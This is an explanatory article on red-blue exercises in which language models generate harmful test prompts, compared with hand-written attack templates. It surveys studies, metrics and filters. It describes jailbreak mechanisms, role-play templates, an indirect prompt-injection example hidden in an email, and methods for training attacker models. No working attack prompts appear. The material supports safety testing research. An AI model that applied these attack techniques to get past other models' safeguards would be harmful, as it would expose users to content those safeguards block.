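# Red-Blue Exercises for Generating Harmful Test Prompts, Compared with Hand-Written Attack Templates

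## What red-blue exercises and attack templates are

A red-blue exercise is a safety test in which language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, take opposing roles. The attacker, or red role, writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers from the model being tested, called the target model. Depending on the design, the defender, or blue role, answers the prompts, reviews them before anyone uses them, or learns from them to resist the next batch. A judge reads the target model's answer and decides whether it was harmful. The judge can be a person, another language model or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories).

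The older method is to write such prompts by hand, often using an attack template, which is a fixed wording with a gap where a tester can insert any harmful request. Testers use both methods to find requests that a model should refuse but doesn't, ideally before users do.

### Why a model that refuses still needs hostile tests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Sending a model such requests and counting its refusals tests whether it recognises harm in plain words, but not whether it still refuses when a user rewords the request after a refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent.

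Wei and colleagues, in *Jailbroken* (2023), traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. One, which they called competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one family of attacks, the user adds a harmless-looking instruction about how the reply should open. The model complies because training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions, and the attacker hopes that a reply that opens agreeably will continue that way.

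The other weakness is mismatched generalization. A model learns language and reasoning from much more text than it is given to learn refusal. It can therefore understand and answer requests in forms that its safety training never covered, such as a simple cipher or a less common language. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests a consequence of this, that attacks a model resists individually may succeed when combined. If this explanation is right, a test that uses the same kinds of prompts as the safety training will make a model look safer than it is.

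Recent results show the need for such testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. For some models, though, experts needed more and more time to find them. Results were more mixed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research group FAR.AI. Two of the four leading models it compared, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Even strong safeguards sometimes fail, and an attacker can try more than once. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's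 Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026.

A model can also fail by over-refusing, which means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore rewards a model both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. One of the index's five component tests checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests when common adversarial techniques are used.

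### Where the red and blue roles come from

The colours come from war gaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The US military was using "red team" as a formal term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In the 1980s, the National Security Agency carried the practice into computer security, where independent evaluators posed as intruders to look for weaknesses in classified systems.

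The roles of the two sides also come from computer security. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack. Its purpose is to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and what works against it. The entry uses "blue team" for either the group that defends a system during the mock attack or a group that inspects a network for weaknesses and recommends fixes, often before any red team arrives. A neutral white team referees the exercise.

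Both meanings of "blue" have rough counterparts among language models, so the word "defender" can be ambiguous. A target model that has to answer hostile prompts is like the network under attack. A model that inspects prompts and sends some of them back is closer to the inspector, although it inspects the attack. The judge does part of the white team's work.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested red-team exercises for AI several years before chatbots came into wide use, and treated the blue team as optional. It also asked whether such exercises could detect most serious weaknesses or whether the attack surface was too broad. This is a natural worry about a system that accepts any sentence as input. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls the term's meaning for AI "fuzzy", since the practices behind it are still forming. Majumdar and colleagues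 object that AI developers have narrowed red-teaming from a broad exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in single models, and so neglect the products, users and organisations around them. The objection applies to most red-blue exercises between language models, which test little beyond what a model writes in reply to a prompt.

### From paid writers to models that write

Two studies from 2022 show the move from human to machine attackers. The study that used machine attackers appeared some months before the one that used human attackers, but people had been paid to write attacks on chatbots before either study.

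For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant "behave badly" in open-ended conversations. Most came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At every turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers did not define "harmful" and relied on the workers' own judgment.

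The study produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Models trained on human ratings through reinforcement learning (training by reward) became harder to attack as they grew larger. Plain models, and models that were only instructed to be helpful and harmless, showed no such trend. The hardest system to attack drafted sixteen replies and showed the worker only the two least harmful, though it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The study also showed a limit of hand-written attacks. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of them, so even a collection this large mostly reflects the imagination of a few dozen people.

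In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted more tests, and more varied ones, than they could afford to have people write. An attacker model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The attacker and target were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Prompted with just the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, the attacker wrote half a million questions. Only 3.7% of them drew offensive replies, but that came to 18,444 failures.

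The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% contained the word "invisible". The attacker kept producing versions of one successful question, roughly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, a narrowing called mode collapse. A stronger penalty for drifting from the attacker's original style gave questions about as difficult and varied as those that paid people had written for an earlier dataset. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% of the machine's, and Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other. The success figures all depend on the classifier, which can flag harmless replies and miss offensive ones.

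### Attack templates

Gopher's chatbot was steered by a hand-written introductory prompt but had not been trained to refuse requests, so ordinary questions were enough to draw harmful replies from it. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that plain harmful requests stopped working against models with built-in safety training. Testers then began to wrap those requests in templates.

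A typical template is a role-play or fiction. It casts the model as a character, or sets up a story in which the forbidden answer seems to belong, and leaves a gap for the request. The frame stays the same however harmful the request is. Other templates have no story. They press the model to put the instruction above its safety rules, or they write the request in code or another language.

Specialists disagree about why role-play templates work. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute's guide to attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list role-play under competing objectives, because the model's readiness to adopt a persona conflicts with its safety training. Dong and colleagues group it with translation and ciphers, which put requests in a form where the model follows instructions well but has few safeguards. A developer therefore cannot tell from a role-play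 template's success alone which weakness to repair.

Early testers used templates because they were quick and simple. Pasting a hundred harmful requests into ten templates produces a thousand test prompts. A tester needs no access to the model's internals, and can send the same prompts to several models and compare their answers. Researchers had also used hand-made templates to test earlier language software for specific faults. But a template's fixed wording will not suit every request, and a developer who has seen it can train a model to refuse it. These drawbacks motivate the other approach that Dong and colleagues describe, in which a second model rewrites each request individually while keeping its meaning.

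Templates and rewritten prompts are usually used for jailbreaks, where the person typing is the attacker. In prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material that a model reads, to override what its user or developer asked. For example, if an assistant is summarising a colleague's email, a hidden line in the email might tell it to add an insult to the reply. The user is then the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that users type to override the developer's.

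### The exercise in five steps

Designs vary, but most red-blue exercises are versions of one sequence. The harm in this invented example is an insulting message to a colleague.

1. The seed is the starting material: a harmful request, a rule from a usage policy, or a description of a user. Here it is a one-line request for an insulting message, with a note that the user works in an office and has just lost a promotion to the colleague.
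2. The attacker turns the seed into a candidate, a full prompt of the kind a person might type. Its first attempt tells the story of the promotion at some length and then asks for help in writing to the colleague about it.
3. A reviewer, which may be a model or a simple program, checks the candidate. It asks whether the prompt keeps the intended harm, fits the scenario and could come from a real user, and it may also score how hostile the text is. This candidate goes back. The insult has dropped out along the way, and a courteous letter would satisfy the request.
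4. The attacker revises the prompt in light of that objection. The new version keeps the office and the grievance, and makes clear that the message should humiliate. The reviewer accepts it; otherwise there would be another round.
5. The tester sends the prompt to the target model, and the judge reads the reply. An insulting message counts against the target model. A refusal does not, and neither does a reply that suggests a civil way to raise the grievance.

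Without the third step, the target model would have received the first candidate prompt, written a courteous letter, and been credited with resisting an attack when there was none. A template carries less of this risk because the request goes in word for word, but the resulting prompt may not resemble anything an aggrieved office worker would write.

Some exercises drop or merge steps. Perez and colleagues barely checked their candidate prompts, accepting any that contained a question mark. In their reinforcement learning runs, they also revised the attacker through training rather than the individual prompts.

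After many such tests, the usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the judge found that the target model had misbehaved. Lin and colleagues write it as

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

where D is the set of test prompts, |D| is their number, and I(Qᵢ) is 1 if the model complied with prompt Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. The formula leaves open who or what decides that the model complied, and studies settle that in different ways, from a search for stock phrases of apology to a verdict by another language model.

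## Choosing the roles, the models and the harms to test

Before the attacker writes anything, testers decide what the defender does, what seed the attacker receives, which model acts as the attacker, and what instructions it gets. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the attack success rate, even if the target model stays the same.

### What the defender does

In the simplest arrangement, the defender is the target model and only answers prompts. The exercise then produces an attack success rate for that model and a collection of prompts that worked against it. The exercise itself does not make the model safer, although the developer can use the prompts for training.

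A defender that reviews candidate prompts against acceptance rules yields better tests, but testers learn nothing about the target model until they run the accepted prompts on it. A reviewing model can also help the attacker. In one *AgenticRed* (2026) design, a separate model reads a sorted batch of the attacker's prompts, identifies what the more effective ones have in common, and returns one piece of advice. This makes the attack stronger but not necessarily fairer, since a prompt can become more effective by drifting away from the harm the tester chose.

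A defender can also learn during the exercise by training against the attacker. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), one model writes hostile prompts, a second answers them and a third scores the answers. The scores serve as the second model's reward, and all three models train. This kind of training can produce both a hardened defender and a practised attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes its attacker as a by-product that others can reuse. With ten tries at each harmful request, that attacker succeeded at least once on nearly 56% of requests against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The defender trained alongside it held up better, as expected, because it had practised on that attacker's prompts. A defender's record against its own training partner is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a new attacker. OpenAI also reused its attacker, training it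 by self-play and then using it to harden GPT-5.6, according to *GPT-Red* (2026).

### One model in both roles

The same model can play both sides. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) assigned the roles by instruction alone. In their method, Red-Instruct, they had ChatGPT write both sides of a conversation between a questioner seeking harmful information and an ethical assistant.

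ChatGPT proposed ten topics, with ten subtopics for each. For every subtopic, it wrote conversations in which the questioner kept raising new harmful questions, and the researchers collected twenty questions from each subtopic. They dropped two subtopics, chemistry and political philosophy, after ten attempts produced content warnings or too few harmful questions. The remaining 98 gave 1,960 questions. ChatGPT then wrote up to five conversations around each question, in which the questioner planned every turn in writing and approached its goal indirectly, while the assistant stayed helpful and harmless. This produced 9,536 safe conversations. The researchers then used a jailbreak to get harmful versions of the assistant's replies, and kept 7,356 conversations.

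The method is cheap, but the model's own safeguards can leave gaps in the material. The collection averaged 4.7 harmful conversations per question in mathematics and logic, but only 2.3 in health and medicine. Refusals may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also discarded conversations in the wrong format. Still, a collection built this way may have the fewest examples on the subjects where tests matter most. The safe conversations also don't show that ChatGPT resists attack, because the model was following a script in which the assistant behaves well.

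Red-Instruct's main product was therefore training data. Bhardwaj and Poria used it to train Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, and then attacked the model with their jailbreak, using 200 harmful questions from an earlier study. Training on the safe conversations cut the attack success rate from 87.5% to 76.5%. When they added the harmful conversations as examples to steer away from, the rate was 85.5%, hardly better than before training. They suspect that the harmful examples made training unstable. Yet this second model did best on a multiple-choice test of harmlessness, so recognising the less harmful of two answers is evidently a different skill from withstanding an attack. It scored 81.0%, against 70.7% for the model trained only on safe conversations.

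### What the attacker starts from

Exercises usually start from a list of example requests. A list is easy to share, and laboratories that use the same one can compare their results. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, a study from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, argue for starting from written policies instead. They argue that no fixed list can cover everything users might ask, and that people have to extend it whenever the rules change. Like a template, a list can also end up in a model's safety training, so a better score may mean that the model has memorised the requests rather than become safer.

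The seed also changes what counts as a success. If the seed is a list, the target model's reply must carry out the listed request, whereas any reply that breaks the rules counts if the seed is a policy. For example, a list might include a request for an insulting message to a colleague, while a policy would prohibit messages that demean people and leave the attacker to look for cases.

Hu and colleagues took 14 policies from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, covering subjects from violent crime to defamation and false information about elections. Their attacker, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, received each policy's name and description but no human-written attack strategies. It produced thousands of prompts for each policy. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered every prompt five times, and a prompt counted as successful only if Llama Guard classified all five answers as unsafe.

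An attacker with this much freedom could score well despite mode collapse, so the study does not rely on the success rate alone. It also measures coverage, the share of policies under which more than a tenth of the prompts succeed. For tests in a single language,

Coverage = Σ I(ASRₚ > 0.1) / P

where P is the number of policies, ASRₚ is the success rate under policy p once near-duplicates are gone, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages, as judged by a small language model trained on such messages. Higher is better for all of these.

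Hu and colleagues compared the attacker before and after training on its own successful and unsuccessful prompts:

| Attacker | Coverage | Average success rate | Diversity (topics) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success only | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success, diversity and fidelity | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone made the prompts less varied and less lifelike. Training for all the aims improved every measure over the untrained attacker, but success was lower than with training for success alone. The training examples came from only the nine policies that the untrained attacker had already covered, yet success also rose on the other five. With more than 3,000 examples per policy, results on those five got worse, which suggests that the attacker was overfitting to the policies it had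 trained on.

Coverage rose from nine policies to thirteen although the target model stayed the same. A reader who saw only the first figure might have concluded that Llama 3.1 was safe under five policies, when for four of them the attacker had been too weak. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, high coverage can mean either an effective attacker or an unsafe target, and low coverage is ambiguous in the same way.

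Their attacker writes many prompts at once and keeps the best, without revising them. On HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, this beat PAIR, an older method that revises prompts step by step, when both made the same number of calls to the same attacker model. Its success rate was 98.0% on GPT-4o, compared with PAIR's 56.5%, and 92.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 28.0%. Newer targets were harder to attack. On GPT-5, the success rate was 14% and 23% at the two lowest reasoning settings and zero at the medium setting, where most prompts returned an error instead of an answer. Hu and colleagues suspect a separate filter in front of the model, so the zero may be weak evidence about GPT-5 itself.

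The experiments show that an attacker can work from policies, but they do not compare the harms found using policies with those found using lists. The claim that policies uncover more harms therefore rests mainly on argument, though the argument about memorisation is strong. Testing from policies also depends more on the judge, which has to detect any breach of a broad rule instead of checking for one named behaviour. A sensible compromise is to search from policies and keep a fixed list for comparing models.

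The seed can also be a description of a user, as in the system AutoRed. The attacker then writes as that user, which may make prompts more varied and lifelike, but the tester still has to specify the harm.

### Which model attacks

Well-aligned models often refuse to write attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies typically avoided refusals by using models with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13B. Those models can be poor attackers. When Hu and colleagues replaced Gemma 3 with Vicuna-13B, success on HarmBench fell from 99.5% to 82.0% against GPT-4o, and from 96.0% to 30.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

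Panfilov and colleagues wanted to separate skill from willingness. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models, so that refusals would not distort the comparison, and tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. Stronger models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap between the two models as

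δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here a and t are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores, written as fractions. For a typical target, the fitted line was

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

If both models score 50%, δ is 0 and the predicted success rate is about 31%. If the target scores 73% instead, δ is about −1 and the prediction falls to 7%. These rates favor the attacker because they use the best of four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts at each request. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. An attacker's success also correlated more closely with its scores in the social sciences than with those in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be part of the skill, though the correlation alone cannot establish that.

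They also name a possible exception to their rule, a weak model trained specifically to attack. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, small attackers trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 70% to 91% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Models with their safeguards removed but no attack training succeeded on only 11% to 14%. Judging by the gains the paper lists, most of the trained attackers had scored between 29% and 60% before training, with their ordinary safeguards in place. The comparison shows that willingness to attack is not enough to make a model a good attacker. It does not prove that removing safeguards harms an attacker, because the models without safeguards were different from the ones that were trained.

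A safety-trained model can also learn the attacking role. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) started from Qwen3-8B, a small model with its safety training intact. They wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, including goals for which no reliable judge existed during training.

The training used 15 goals, such as getting the target model to produce insults, profanity or bullying. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the answer. The team combined the examples and disguises into 36,220 training tasks. On each task, the attacker wrote a prompt, the target model answered, and a judge applied the five questions. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2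 for an output in the wrong format.

Training raised the attacker's average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on new tasks for the same 15 goals. On six goals held back from training, the rate rose only from 20.87% to 29.35%, though another version of the attacker, trained against a different target model, reached 37.8%. These six goals mostly concerned programming, such as getting a model to write code that relies on software packages that do not exist. Training therefore helped with new goals, but much less than with new tasks for the original 15.

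The 85% and the 29.35% are not directly comparable, however, because a language model judged the familiar goals with questions like those used in training, while fixed programs judged the new ones, mostly by searching for patterns in the text. These programs sometimes missed real successes and counted some refusals as successes. On some new goals, every version of the attacker scored zero because the automatically written tasks had changed the goal, so the attacker was pursuing a different goal from the one the program checked for. A tester should therefore check that the seed and the judge describe the same harm before treating a zero as a sign of safety.

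The team had seen a related problem in earlier trials with one goal at a time. One scoring program counted any computer code as a success, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script. Training on many goals with more detailed questions largely removed such shortcuts, but it did not make the attacks more varied. Successful prompts from the untrained model were slightly more diverse on average than those from the trained model.

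### How the instructions are worded

The attacker also needs instructions, and the evidence on how much their wording matters is mixed. Hu and colleagues found little effect. Replacing their own attacker instructions with those from PAIR raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 96.0% to 96.5% with Gemma 3 as the attacker, and from 30.5% to 33.0% with Vicuna-13B.

A broader study, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), found larger effects. It reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways in which their instructions differ. Some asked testers to find any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. Some gave worked examples, and some did not define what counted as harmful. Two exercises testing the same system for the same harm could give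 testers instructions with almost nothing in common.

The researchers then ran a simulation with language models as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's 2022 study with crowdworkers. A model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same attacker model wrote 100 prompts for each version. The team sent the prompts to five target models and got 20,812 usable results.

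The effect of more specific instructions varied by type of harm. For harm to autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest wording to 15.3% with the most specific, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7% at the most specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a specific instruction focuses the attacker's search, which reduces success if the target model is well defended in that area or the search becomes too narrow.

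Success also varied with other features of the instructions. It was higher with worked examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without) but lower with definitions of harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without). Short and long instructions did better than medium ones. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not vary these features independently. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so some other difference between the originals could explain the result.

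The researchers estimated that a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by about 1.24. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20% respectively. The estimates are rough because there were only five targets and three kinds of harm, but by this measure the choice of harm mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The main patterns held when a leading commercial model was used as the attacker, and also when it was the target. Human testers might respond differently to the same instructions.

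The disagreement with Hu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the surrounding instructions. They also counted a request as a success if any of its thirty best prompts worked, which can hide differences in how often individual prompts succeed. Feffer and colleagues changed the harm itself and averaged over all the attacks. Wording may matter less to a tester who can make thousands of attempts and keep the best. But even many attempts will reveal little about a harm that the instructions never mention. If a report gives a success rate without the instructions, readers can't tell what the attacker was looking for.

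| Decision | Choice | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Answers as the target | Gives a direct measure of one model |
| | Reviews candidates | Removes unsuitable prompts before the test |
| | Trains as an opponent | Can produce a safer model and a reusable attacker |
| Seed | List of requests | Makes results easy to compare |
| | Written policy | Reaches cases that nobody listed and is easy to update |
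| | Description of a user | May make prompts more varied and lifelike |
| Attacker | Capable general model | Needs no training, if it accepts the role |
| | Small trained model | Can beat much larger targets |
| Instructions | Broad | Leave the attacker room to search |
| | Specific | Test a harm that the developer already worries about |
| | With worked examples | Went with higher success in the simulation |

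## Checking candidate prompts for suitability and toxicity

After the attacker writes a batch of candidate prompts, a reviewer decides which are fit to use as tests. A prompt that has lost its harm, like the first draft about the promotion, makes the target model look safer than it is. A prompt that depends on powers no real attacker has can make the model look less safe, because it may fail a test it would never face in use.

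Reviewers check each candidate prompt for suitability and toxicity. A prompt is suitable if it is a fair test of the harm the tester chose. Toxicity is how hostile or offensive a text is, and reviewers can measure it in the prompt, the target model's answer, or both. "Suitability" is not an established term, and researchers more often name one part of it, such as validity, relevance or intent fidelity.

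### Four questions about suitability

Take again the invented request for an insulting message to a colleague who won a promotion. A reviewer would ask four things about each candidate:

- Does it keep the original harmful intent? A prompt that asks for help in clearing the air has lost it.
- Does it fit the scenario? A prompt about a neighbour's barking dog may still ask for an insult, but it no longer tests the office case.
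- Does it stay within what a real attacker could do? A person typing into a chat window cannot rewrite the developer's instructions.
- Does it read like something a real user would write? Someone angry at a colleague is unlikely to begin with four pages of legal definitions.

The answers can conflict. Any attacker can copy an attack template from a web forum, but the template doesn't read like anything an ordinary user would write. The tester has to decide whether the exercise is about determined attackers or everyday users before the reviewer can sensibly apply the last question.

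Most exercises automate at least part of the review. *AutoRed* (2025) uses a model to score large batches of candidates, keeps the high scorers and returns the rest to the attacker for rewriting. Simple programs can catch some faults with less computation. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a program sets a prompt's score to zero when code blocks, headings or numbered lists suggest that the attacker has begun to answer the harmful request itself, a common fault in long conversations. A rule like this can wrongly reject a prompt, such as one in which a user pastes a numbered list of grievances. Testers will notice such mistakes only if they read a random sample of the rejected prompts as well as the accepted ones.

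### Keeping the intent

The easiest way to get a model to comply is to ask for something harmless, so an attacker that earns rewards for compliance tends to drift away from the harm. In *RvB* (2026), the judge watches for such drift while it decides whether an attack has worked. Another approach is to build the intent into the attacker's score. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, use the rule

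R = S × I

where R is the attacker's reward, S scores how far the target model complied, and I scores how well the original intent survived. All three run from 0 to 1. The first factor is

S = (1 − r)(s + c) / 2

r is 1 if the target refused and 0 if it did not, s is how specific the answer was, and c is how convincing it was. A refusal reduces the reward to zero. A separate judge model determines I by comparing the answer with the original request.

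Multiplying matters because an average lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on the other. Suppose the attacker has three candidates for the insulting message:

| Candidate | S | I | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a full reply, but a nearly courteous one | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Draws a message with some real barbs | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Asks plainly for humiliation and gets almost nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

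Averaging picks the courteous letter, and an attacker trained on averages would learn to write more prompts like it. Multiplying picks the barbed message.

Markasserithodi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the product eliminates such shortcuts. A fourth candidate with full compliance and an intent score of only 0.4 would get 0.40 and beat the barbed message. Requiring a minimum intent score, say 0.5, would exclude such candidates. The product also doesn't show why a score is low. A candidate with S = 1.0 and I = 0.3 gets the same 0.30 as one with S = 0.3 and I = 1.0, though the first has drifted from the intent and the second has met a well-defended target. Testers who record both factors can tell these cases apart.

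Using the product to decide which prompts count in a safety test would be a more serious mistake. The plain request for humiliation has the lowest product of the three, but it is the most faithful to the seed, and the target model handled it well. Discarding it would remove one of the model's successes and raise the attack success rate without any change in the model. The product is a sensible way to reward an attacker or choose which prompts to develop further, but for a test, the reviewer should judge the intent alone, preferably before the target model has answered.

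The intent score in CHASE cannot be used that way because it depends on the answer. People checked the judge's scores on a scale from 0, for a flat refusal, to 5, for an answer that fulfilled every part of the request. A refusal therefore gets a low intent score even if the prompt repeated the request word for word, so a low score can mean either that the attacker drifted from the request or that the target was cautious. The plain request in the table could hardly have scored 1.0. *Learning to Attack and Defend* avoids this problem by also scoring the prompt itself. Its language-model judge rates the prompt's faithfulness to the goal, its coherence and its use of the assigned strategy, then multiplies the three ratings, so a fluent prompt with the wrong goal gets a low score.

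An intent judge can make mistakes. Three of the CHASE researchers rated 100 pairs of prompts and answers, and the judge's scores correlated with their average at 0.841, where 1 is a perfect match. The raters agreed less well with one another, with pairwise kappa between 0.467 and 0.702 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A difference between intent scores of 0.5 and 0.6 is therefore too small to decide between two candidates. The prompts in this check also came from an existing dataset. An attacker trained to get high scores from the judge may find errors that ordinary prompts never expose, so having people rate its highest-scoring prompts would be more informative.

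### Limits on what the attacker can change

How much an attacker can change matters most for prompt injection. An attacker model that can freely edit everything the target reads could cheat, for example by changing how the target's search tool works when a real adversary could only have edited one web page.

OpenAI's rules for *GPT-Red* allow the attacker to change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprotected files, but not the user's own instruction files. Programs and language models then reject attacks that break the rules. Some checks confirm that the planted text matches the format the tool would return and stays within a length limit. Others keep the test valid. For example, if the attacker replaces an image in a document, the new image must preserve the facts that the target needs for the user's task, because without them the target would fail the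 task even if it ignored the planted instruction. Invalid attacks earn no reward, so training gives the attacker no incentive to produce more.

OpenAI judged these checks highly effective based on a qualitative assessment. Counting the valid attacks the checks rejected and the invalid ones they accepted would give stronger evidence, and a tester could do this by having people label a few hundred decisions.

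OpenAI added two filters for jailbreaks. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. If a user asks the target model to translate an insulting message into Spanish, the output is harmful, but the model has not added any new insult. Without this filter, the attacker could earn rewards by writing the harmful content itself and having the target model repeat it.

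The boundary is not always clear. Someone might paste in a weak insult and ask for a much crueller one. That is more than a superficial change, but a crude filter would reject the prompt too. Comparing the answer with the prompt to see how much of the harmful content is new would separate the cases better than looking at the prompt alone.

The other filter rejects attacks that do not resemble plausible user conversations. This removes text that works only because of a quirk in the model, but it may also remove much of what real attackers send. An earlier survey cited by Markasserithodi and colleagues found that 98% of jailbreak prompts collected in the wild relied on pretence, mostly role-play. How many of those would pass depends on the filter. A tester can measure this by running a sample of known jailbreaks through it and counting the rejections.

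### Short and direct requests

A stricter idea of realism appears in the work of Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, a system that writes new tests on demand so that models cannot have memorised them. It covers safety, over-refusal, privacy and factual errors. For most of these tests, each candidate has to pass three gates:

1. A program checks its structure to confirm that it belongs to the kind of test in question.
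2. A second check confirms that the expected behaviour follows from an outside source. For the safety tests, the main source is a public collection of reported AI incidents.
3. A language model rates its quality.

Under the instructions for safety tests, prompts should be one to three sentences long, under 500 characters, and free of role-play or hypothetical framing. The stated reason is that real users type concise requests. Such prompts measure whether a model recognises a plainly worded harmful request, but they reveal less about whether it would recognise a disguised one.

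The finished tests do not always follow these instructions. Deniz and colleagues print three safety items drawn at random from the benchmark, and two of them present the request as fiction. A later step may have added the fictional frames, since 938 of the 1,768 safety prompts are altered versions of other prompts. Even when a generator is told to avoid role-play, its output still needs to be checked. A simple search for phrases such as "fictional scenario" would have caught at least one of the two.

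Prompts can also lose their harmful intent. One prompt quoted from the safety tests asks for a comedy routine that gently teases wedding customs without offending anyone. Writing the routine would be harmless, so the prompt could not reveal a failure to refuse, and a judge would probably rate the answer as safe.

To estimate how often the labels were wrong, two people independently read 200 random safety prompts and sorted them into safe, unsafe and borderline. They agreed on 93.5%. In eight of the 13 disagreements, one reader chose borderline and the other unsafe, and in only two did one choose safe and the other unsafe. The labels seem fairly reliable, but the readers judged only harm, so their agreement doesn't show whether real users would write these prompts.

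After the gates comes a further selection, in which the system favours prompts that some models handle well and others do not. Its measure of this is

separability = p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that respond acceptably. If every model refuses a harmful request, p is 1 and the separability is 0. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the models fail. This is a good way to compare models, since a prompt that everyone refuses cannot tell them apart. But it also removes many suitable prompts precisely because models handle them well. On the resulting safety tests, the best and worst models were 47.7 percentage points apart, compared with 14.1 on an older fixed benchmark. Some of that wider gap reflects real differences that the older tests had hidden, and some follows from choosing prompts that divide models. The failure rates should not be read as the chance that a model will comply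 with a typical harmful request.

### Hostile prompts and harmful answers

Toxicity checks usually rely on a classifier that scores a text from 0 to 1. The evidence suggests that keeping only the highest-scoring candidates, because they look like the hardest tests, would discard many of the prompts that matter.

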